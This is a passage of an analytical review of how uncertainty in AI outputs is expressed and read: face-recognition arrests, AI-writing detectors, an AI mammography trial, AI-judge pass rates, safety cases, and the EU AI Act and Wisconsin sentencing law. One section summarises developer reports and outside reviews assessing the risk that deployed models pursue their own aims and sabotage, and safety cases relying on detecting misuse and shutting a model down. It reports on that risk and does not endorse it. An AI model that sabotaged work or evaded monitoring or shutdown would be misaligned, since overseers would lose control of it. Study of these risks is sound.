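Earlier tests of different software had already shown how much the threshold matters. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated facial recognition for London's Metropolitan Police, and Computer Weekly reports that the results were equitable across gender and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory's Tony Mansfield told members of parliament that the software was biased against Black people at low thresholds, but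 that he believed police didn't use them. The equitable results at 0.6 therefore don't support using the system at a lower threshold. The Home Office has since had the laboratory test another algorithm, made by IDEMIA, for a new national service, and those results will also apply only if police use the settings tested.

### From a lead to an arrest

In the United States, the best-known failures happened after the face recognition search. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling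 that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Other cases follow the same pattern. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges that North Dakota police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida making the same mistake. Treating a match as probable cause is role mismatch, because a match can suggest whom to investigate but is not enough to justify an arrest.

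One of the Jacksonville cases also shows how a mistaken conclusion can persist. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom a court separated from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report survived. Xia and colleagues warn that stored signals can influence later decisions in ways nobody can trace back to the original estimate. An employer or officer who found such a report might see an arrest without knowing about the face search behind it.

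CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The count can't give an error rate because it doesn't include the number of searches or the correct arrests that followed them. It probably also misses wrongly arrested people who had no alibi or accepted a plea deal.

The Kentucky allegations fit the certainty trough in one respect, since a user of the software supposedly had less doubt than its limitations warranted. But the department's own policy warned about those limitations. If the complaint is right, that warning did not affect the detective's decision.

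Li and Zhao (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. They argue that procedures usually cover the normal case but omit the cases where the rule fails, and that "keep a human in the loop" is not a task because it doesn't specify what the human has to find out. For example, "complex cases go to a human" is vague, whereas an instruction to escalate when the customer's needs are unclear identifies what the human has to resolve.

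A rule that a match is "only a lead" has the same weakness. Detectives can learn from it what a match can't establish, but not what evidence would be enough. A more useful rule might require evidence that places the candidate at the scene and doesn't depend on their appearance. Li and Zhao's paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether more specific rules work. They also point out that a permanent record of who made which mistake can discourage people from reporting failures that could help improve the rule.

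Better procedures wouldn't satisfy every critic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that police face recognition is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### AI-writing detectors in universities

Universities face a similar problem when software suggests that an AI wrote a student's essay. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in 2023. It reports the percentage of the text that it classifies as AI-written. A lecturer could easily misread a score of 40% as a 40% chance that the student cheated. Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%, because false alarms are more common in that range.

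Turnitin said that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Vanderbilt University, which had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, calculated that a 1% error rate could have led to about 750 false accusations. The university disabled the detector in August 2023 and also complained that Turnitin had not explained how it worked.

How often a flag is right depends on how many students used AI, which a university doesn't know and the detector's report on an essay doesn't show. Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 85 of those and nine others, so about 90% of the flags are right. If only ten are AI-written, it flags eight or nine of those and about ten others, so fewer than half are right.

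The error rate may also be much higher for some students. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers and found that the detectors labelled an average of 61% as AI-written. The detectors rarely made this mistake on essays by American schoolchildren. Turnitin was not among the seven, and detectors have improved. Jabarian and Imas reported in 2025 that the best of those they tested almost never labelled longer human-written texts as AI-written. They suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can accept and then choose a detector and threshold that meet it, which would let a university decide how much harm is acceptable instead of relying on a supplier's default setting.

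Problems can arise when the procedure is less clear, as at the Australian Catholic University. The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It also said it dismissed any case that rested only on the AI detector's report. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

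The quarter is not the detector's error rate, because staff may have dismissed some cases where they couldn't prove real misconduct, and some of the students they penalised may have been innocent. Accused students sometimes had to hand over notes and search histories, and some waited months for a decision. So even where a score alone was not enough to find a student guilty, the student could still have to show who wrote the essay.

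### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested an AI score and the procedure around it together. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a procedure in which an AI score determined the number of readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the steps:

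1. The software gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score, but they first read the images without the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. They were to recall women in the highest 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.
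5. If the software produced no score, the examination got the standard two readers.

The last rule set out what to do when a score was missing. This avoids a problem seen in the experiment on withheld predictions, where clinicians had to work out for themselves what "the model defers to you" meant.

The researchers also decided in advance when they might stop. They expected two readers to find about five cancers per 1,000 women, and could halt the trial if the AI-supported group fell to three. They planned this check for when 80,000 women had enrolled. The actual figure was 6.1, and the data also showed what each category had meant in practice:

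| AI risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Highest 1% (also counted in the row above) | 490 | 2 | 136 | 277.6 |

A hospital can use this table to see the effect of changing its threshold. Lowering it from 10 to 8 would require a second reading of 6,351 more examinations, in a group where one reader had found 30 cancers.

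*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) adds the interval cancers, the cancers that doctors found after a clear screening and before the next one was due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

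| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The most important check is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure therefore narrowly met its target, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduces interval cancers.

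These results reflect the whole procedure, so the trial can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the marks or of letting radiologists see the score. The researchers showed the score deliberately, hoping it would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones.

Other procedures have produced different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish study in which detection rose by 4% when AI replaced one of the two readers. Detection rose by 13.8% in a Korean programme where AI supported single readers. The review advises against using the combined average because the trials addressed different questions. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that MASAI was limited to one country, one AI system and one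 type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were fairly experienced.

### Why the score worked better in screening

The screening software was right about as often as the hypothetical face search. Radiologists found cancer in 28% of the women in its highest category, and 32% of the face search's candidates were correct at the strict threshold. The main difference was what people did next. In MASAI, a high score led to a second reader and perhaps further tests, and a biopsy could correct a mistake before treatment, whereas in the American cases the next step was allegedly an arrest.

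The users also didn't behave as the certainty trough would predict. The radiologists hadn't built the software, but they recalled only 39% of the women in its highest category, even though they were told to recall all but the obvious false positives. Hernström and colleagues credit this independence with keeping false alarms low. It could also have caused some missed cancers, though the overall interval cancer rate makes a large number unlikely. That rate doesn't show what happened to these particular women.

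Access to independent evidence may explain these cases better than distance from the technology. A radiologist can examine the same image with skills that don't depend on the software. A detective who looks at two similar faces is mostly repeating the comparison the software made, and a lecturer may have no reliable way to tell who wrote a paragraph. This explanation is tentative because nobody measured how certain the people in these cases were.

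Follow-up is also easier in medicine. The researchers used pathology reports and a cancer registry to find out which women had cancer, including some whom the screening had missed. Police could record whether each candidate from their searches turned out to be the right person, although unsolved cases would leave gaps. Universities have a harder task because they often can't confirm who wrote a disputed essay. They can test a detector on essays written before AI chatbots existed, which would show how often it wrongly flags their own students' work but not how many current cheats it catches.

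Feedback may have improved the screening results over time. Radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI support among the first 80,000 women. Among the remaining 26,000, they found about 57% more, as calculated from the published counts. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software, and perhaps came to trust it more as they saw the results for women they had recalled. The difference could also be due to chance.

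Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once they know that it has proved safe. A software update could also change what a score of 10 means, so a threshold that was safe in the trial could become unsafe without anyone changing it. The researchers therefore want hospitals that adopt such a system to keep monitoring its performance.

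## How is uncertainty written into safety and assurance documents, and how is it read there?

Hospital boards, bank risk committees and regulators have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to permit a particular use of an AI system, whereas a user decides whether to believe one answer. These bodies usually work from an assurance document, such as an evaluation report, a risk report or a safety case.

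Xia and colleagues point out that governance can't restore an uncertainty signal that the system's components have already lost. The figures that do reach governance are often taken to mean more than they did originally. For example, "80% passed" in a test log describes some past outputs, but when the figure is repeated in a release document, it supports a claim about what the system will do for its users.

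There is little evidence on how institutions read safety and assurance documents, although there is plenty of advice on how to write them. Most of this section therefore draws on worked examples and on published reviews of one developer's reports.

### When one AI grades another

Evaluation reports often give a pass rate for thousands of answers. People can't grade that many cheaply, so developers use a second language model as a judge. The judge sometimes fails right answers and passes wrong ones. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails.

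Suppose a system gets 500 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 450 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones. The report gives a pass rate of 60%, although the true figure is 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The raw rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the judge's rate of passing wrong answers times the share of answers that are wrong. Solving for the true rate gives:

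corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With this judge, a raw score of 60% is corrected to 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%, and a raw score of 80% to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at 75%. Raw scores are too high below that point and too low above it, so a poor judge makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

The correction also makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.6 enlarges any chance error in the raw rate by two thirds, and the developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of human-graded answers, which adds more chance error. The table applies the formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues to 1,000 test answers and a human-graded sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

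| Raw pass rate | 95% interval if the judge's mistakes are ignored | Corrected rate | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57–63% | 50% | 39–60% |
| 80% | 78–82% | 83% | 75–94% |

The narrow, uncorrected intervals look more scientific but are close to worthless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated tests with this judge 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. Except at a few of those rates, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

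More test answers would hardly help, because the human-graded sample is so small. Even with an unlimited number, the interval around 50% would extend about nine points either way. If the same people had graded 200 of the system's answers themselves, without the AI judge, the margin would have been about seven points. A judge that is equally good at both tasks must be right about 85% of the time to beat human grading on the same budget. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though the stronger ones came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

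A developer can spread the cost of human grading by reusing one human-graded sample for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this needs a specific justification, because the judge may be more lenient towards some models than others. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher. According to the paper's checklist, developers should state whether a score is corrected, how accurate the judge was and which sources of random variation the interval covers.

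The correction still works if the share of right answers differs between the test and the graded sample, but not if the judge's error rate differs between them. It also assumes that the human graders are always right.

Suppose the organisation requires a pass rate of 80%. A corrected result of 83% seems to meet the requirement, but the interval of 75% to 94% is too wide to establish whether the system does. A board that received only the raw result would see a system almost exactly at the required rate, with a margin of two points, and would not know how inconclusive the test was.

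### From test results to operating limits

Another way to write uncertainty into a document is to permit only the uses that the evidence covers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a template in which evidence supports arguments, which support claims. Many of these claims have explicit limits. One is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. Another also includes what must happen outside the limits, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

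A safety claim that states which uses it covers is often more useful than a confidence figure, because an operator can see when a use falls outside it. But in the 112 studies that Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed, authors often claimed that a system was "no worse than" another without establishing how safe the other one was or how large a difference would matter. Many also did not specify how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence had to be. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring and governance after release.

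Lee, Zhu and colleagues' own case study shows how easily a threshold can become ambiguous. A government agency tested GPT-4o as a replacement for one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 2.8% for a human and the AI and 3.0% for two humans. The acceptance limit was 5%, and the researchers conclude that the agency can safely adopt the system.

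The 5% is a limit on the difference between the two rates in one place and on the AI's rate itself in another. Under the first reading, an AI inconsistency rate of nearly 8% would pass, although that is more than double the human rate. The difference of 0.2 points is also tiny for a sample of 200. If the rates are shares of bids, it is less than half a bid, and the 95% interval for the AI's rate would run from about 1% to 6%, with its upper end above the 5% limit.

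Even a precise result would only support a claim about consistency, while the case study makes a claim about fairness. Two reviewers who both favour large, familiar suppliers will be very consistent without being fair. Treating consistency as evidence of fairness is object drift, and the case study's readers may have no reason to look for it.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, base permissions directly on test results. They tested whether five models would give exactly the same output when a bank repeated a request. The tasks were answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and setting 16 times. The table shows the results with the models' usual randomness switched off.

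| Identical outputs | Models | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on every task | Granite-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | All regulated tasks |
| 56–100%, depending on the task | Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Medium | Structured tasks only, such as database queries |
| 12.5% on every task | GPT-OSS-120B | No regulated tasks |

Banks have good reason to want a model that gives the same answer every time, since they may have to reproduce a decision for an auditor months later. But with only 16 runs, the 95% interval for a perfect score starts at 80.6%. A model that gave a different answer once in 20 runs on average would still have a 44% chance of a perfect score.

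Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they "measure repeatability, not correctness", but in their tables they label the top group "Low" risk and "Full" compliance. A model that gave the same wrong figure every time would belong in that group. Someone who reads the caveat can treat the result as one requirement among several, but a manager who receives only the list of approved models can't tell that nobody tested accuracy.

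### How sure is a safety case?

Most safety cases end in a yes-or-no claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how sure a reader should be of such a claim.

They distinguish the risk stated in a claim from confidence in that claim. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions are right 95% of the time, then the forecast is sun and the confidence in it is 95%. Similarly, a developer might have little confidence in a claim that there is no risk, but more confidence in a claim that the risk is below some limit.

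Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. It has three main stages:

1. Check that the argument is logically sound, so that the main claim really follows from the smaller ones.
2. Look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. The team must disprove each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a minor remaining risk. Until then, the main claim counts as unsupported.
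3. Assign a probability to each smaller claim and assumption, then combine them.

They applied this to part of an existing template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. The claim in that part is that if the model did enable a new kind of attack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. That depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five and switching the model off within one more. These three steps and four supporting assumptions give seven probabilities to combine.

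The simplest way to combine confidence values is to multiply them. With illustrative values from 0.6 to 0.9, the result is 0.17. A more cautious way is to add up the doubts (one minus each confidence value) and subtract the total from one. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than one, so the lowest possible confidence is zero.

Overall confidence falls quickly even when every part looks strong. If each of the seven parts is 95% certain, multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 70% overall. To reach 95% overall, each part must be 99.3% certain, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

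Some of this pessimism comes from the arithmetic. Each extra claim lowers the total, so a team that states all its assumptions gets a worse score than one that leaves them unstated. Multiplying also treats the claims as independent, although one well-funded team might be responsible for all three steps. The cautious method's lower limit holds even if the claims depend on each other, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among the method's assumptions. But it is only a minimum, and a minimum of zero is compatible with any level of confidence.

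Estimating the probabilities is the harder problem. There is no good record for estimating how often executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. The chance of missing a kind of attack that nobody has thought of is even harder to estimate. Monitoring is supposed to detect such attacks, but nobody can be sure it would, and judging how likely it is to miss them requires knowing what they would be like.

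Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or futurist. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The panel estimated a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage a shutdown and a 69% chance that serious attacks would stay undisclosed. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the standard deviations for all eight doubts were between four and seven percentage points.

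They value this reproducibility, and an outside reviewer could repeat the exercise. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven of the eight estimates also fell between 62% and 73%, which hardly separates the serious doubts from the minor ones. The panel had been better calibrated than the human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, but those questions, unlike these doubts, had known outcomes.

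Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are better for making comparisons than for measuring overall confidence. In their example, removing the doubt about detecting attacks raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing the doubt about shutting the model down raises it only to 0.20. A team could therefore reasonably work on detection first, even if it didn't believe any of the three totals.

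### What to tell an executive

The person who approves a release may not have the time or training to read the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend a visual summary with separate ratings for evidence quality, argument quality, agreement among outside experts and numerical confidence. In their mock-up, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would prompt questions.

Separate ratings are a sensible idea, because one overall score would hide the difference between a sound argument with poor data and good data that doesn't support the conclusion. They also advise developers to:

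- define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a stated probability of losing a stated number of lives or dollars
- describe a 10% chance of harm as such and not as a 90% chance of safety, since positive framing may encourage risk-taking
- show a range of possible losses and their probabilities where the data allow it
- have someone sign a statement explaining why they judge the case sound and which doubts they explored

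This advice draws mainly on research into medical and other risk communication. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people who didn't design a summary run randomised trials to test whether readers understand it. They offer their own charts as illustrations, but their analysis could not have produced the second, a curve of possible losses.

### "Very low" risk and an outside reviewer

Developers' real risk reports mostly express uncertainty in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that the company's deployed models might act on aims of their own and contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

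METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its conclusion of "very low" risk to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and to future models within a stated scope. Readers therefore have to check that scope to know whether the conclusion covers a newer model.

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

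That last point matters for anyone using the review to judge the release, because the evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic made the decision. A few weeks of heavy use could well reveal surprising abilities, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, six weeks would pass without one about 99.9% of the time.

METR gave a less favourable verdict on Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research and development. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's general risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating this work was also very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

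This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But a board that approved a system because of the argument would have lost its grounds for approval, whatever the true risk. Both reports used the phrase "very low", and a reader who saw only that phrase could not have known that one argument had satisfied the reviewer, with reservations, and the other had not.

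Readers also have to match each review to the right version of a report. In a post of 12 March 2026, METR said it had reviewed a version of the sabotage report dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March, and that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second. METR's post of 8 May 2026 likewise includes an original and an updated review of the research section. In both cases METR saw material that the public could not, so its judgement is better informed, but outsiders can't check all of it.

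Outside review remains partly voluntary. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request such a review of the next risk report, in August 2026, but hadn't done so. The company's report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz considers a month's delay quite long at the current pace of development, and a release in the meantime could easily make the assessment out of date.

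### When nobody can rule out a danger

When a test result is inconclusive, the decision to release a system depends on where the developer places the burden of proof. The corrected pass rate of 83%, for example, has an interval of 75% to 94%, which includes the required 80%. The developer can release the system if its rule is to do so unless tests show that the system falls short, but not if tests must first show that it meets the requirement. A document that gives the result without the rule therefore doesn't fully explain the decision.

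Anthropic applied the stricter kind of rule to safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it had not established that the model was capable enough to require these protections but that, unlike with earlier models, it could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI made a similar choice when it launched ChatGPT agent two months later. As a precaution, it treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

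Both companies responded to the doubt by adding safeguards and releasing the model. This is a reasonable way to act without waiting for proof of danger. But once a developer assumes that a model may be dangerous, the safety case depends on evidence that the safeguards work, and that evidence is also uncertain.

If a developer cancels a release and says only that the model fell short of its standards in safety tests, readers learn that a test result can stop a release, but not how the developer handles uncertainty. The same statement could describe a clear failure or a narrow one, and readers would need the scores, their margins of error and the pass mark to tell which it was.

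### Should confidence be a number?

The best argument for stating risks in numbers is that words hide disagreement. Readers differ widely over everyday terms such as "likely", and they probably differ more over "very low" when the subject is a catastrophe. One director might take it to mean one in 100 and another one in a million, so they could approve the same report while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of 10,000. Numbers also show how small doubts add up. When seven claims each sound nearly certain, few people would guess how much doubt remains about whether all seven are true.

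Critics reply that a figure such as 95% looks like a measurement when it may be the product of several guesses. This is a serious objection to putting one overall probability on a safety case. Developers can't check a one-in-1,000 estimate of catastrophe against hundreds of outcomes, as forecasters can with daily weather. Requiring a figure would also give teams a reason to adjust their guesses until the overall probability was high enough, or to leave out claims that lowered it.

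The objection is much weaker against numbers that come from measurement. A developer can count a judge's mistakes, the repeated outputs that differ, or the staged attacks that monitoring catches, and it has little excuse for reporting these counts without an uncertainty interval. It can also time a shutdown drill, but it should not present the result as the probability that executives would accept the lost revenue in a real emergency, because a drill doesn't test that.

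For claims that nobody can measure, a wide range with reasons seems better than a single figure or "very low" alone. If risk assessors believe the chance of an event is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 a year, they can give that range, label it as judgement and explain what would change it. A board might still disagree, but it would know the estimate and the reasons for it.

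## What do regulators and courts ask to be told, and what do they do with it?

Developers choose most of what goes into a risk report, including how to express their doubts. The law gives them less choice about what to tell the organisations that use their systems. Courts are still working out what a judge or jury needs to know before relying on an AI's output. Legal texts show what developers and litigants have to disclose, but are poor evidence of how anyone uses that information.

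### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must give deployers instructions for use. These have to cover:

- how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this
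- known circumstances that could change its accuracy
- its performance on particular groups of people, where appropriate
- information that helps deployers interpret its output, where applicable

Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but this duty doesn't cover the accuracy figures.

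These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Authorities have therefore not yet been able to enforce them.

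*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that some other transparency duties were not postponed. One requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Like the medical disclaimers that have become rare in chatbots, this tells users what kind of adviser they have but doesn't help them spot a doubtful answer.

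Even a correct overall accuracy figure can mislead someone deciding a single case. Suppose a system checks 10,000 benefit applications and gets 95% of them right. Its accuracy is 98% for the 9,000 applicants with regular wages but only 68% for the 1,000 who are self-employed. A caseworker who relies on the overall figure will expect a 5% chance of error for a self-employed applicant, when the actual chance is 32%.

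The Act partly solves this problem, since the provider would have to disclose that self-employment affects accuracy if it knew. The caseworker could then check those 1,000 applications more carefully, but would still not know which 320 the system had got wrong. That would require a signal for each case, and a provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy without supplying one.

Medical regulation has a similar limitation. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report confidence intervals with their performance figures. A doctor can't use these intervals to work out how likely the device is to be wrong about a particular patient.

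The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, links uncertainty more directly to a decision. Developers who sign it agree to define acceptable levels of risk and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests missed some of what a model can do. Without that margin, a developer could report a wide range of possible results and then act as if the middle of the range were certain. But developers decide how large the margin should be, so two companies could follow the code and make different decisions on the same evidence.

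### Can the law make people resist automation bias?

The AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
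- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- interrupt the system

This duty is to make good oversight possible, which is easier than achieving it. A provider could meet it by supplying clear explanations and an override button, even if the people given them never use either.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no explanation for this in the Act's drafting history. The omission of other biases could matter in practice. For example, when an AI withheld one of its predictions, some clinicians may have settled on the diagnoses it still displayed, which would be availability bias.

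Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider might design a display that makes doubtful results look certain, and a deployer might give its staff too little time to question them. Both could meet their own obligations and still contribute to automation bias that neither could solve alone.

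Telling overseers about automation bias may not prevent it either. In the experiments described earlier, general wariness led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. The clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" correctly identified what the message meant but still missed more needed treatments. Holding a training certificate or passing a quiz is therefore weak evidence that someone can oversee a system.

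*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how authorities could check whether oversight works, and summarises the Act's demands on overseers, which include knowing when not to use an output. One way to test that ability would be to give overseers cases with known answers and count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they overturn.

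Counting only overrides would be misleading. In the earlier example, a user rejected 30 of an AI's 100 answers at random, throwing out about 24 right answers and six wrong ones. An inspector who saw only the 30 overrides might conclude that the user was exercising independent judgement.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. How much this helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each would wrongly confirm 20 of 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both would confirm about four. If the same close resemblances fool them both, they could both confirm the same 20, as many as one person would alone.

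The Act requires separate verification but doesn't specify what evidence the two people must use, so both could look at the same two faces. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Written cautions for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an American court considered the difference between a general score and an individual case. Eric Loomis's sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sending him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge them properly because the company kept its method secret.

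The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without the scores. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any sentencing report that includes the scores to warn judges that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it calculates the scores
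- the scores rely on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates members of minorities as high-risk
- its developers designed it to help prison authorities with decisions after sentencing

The last caution is about using the score for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and the court responded by restricting what judges could use it for. This is stronger than a warning alone, because a judge who accepts the warning might still not know what to do differently.

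The cautions specify the kinds of doubt but not how large each one is. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* criticised the cautions for this reason and expressed doubt that they would make judges meaningfully more sceptical.

Research on similar scores suggests that they often change decisions less than either supporters or critics expect. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making pretrial release decisions saw a risk assessment for only some cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the decisions. Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after it required judges to consider pretrial risk assessments. The share of defendants released rose slightly, but the effect faded as judges returned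 to their old habits.

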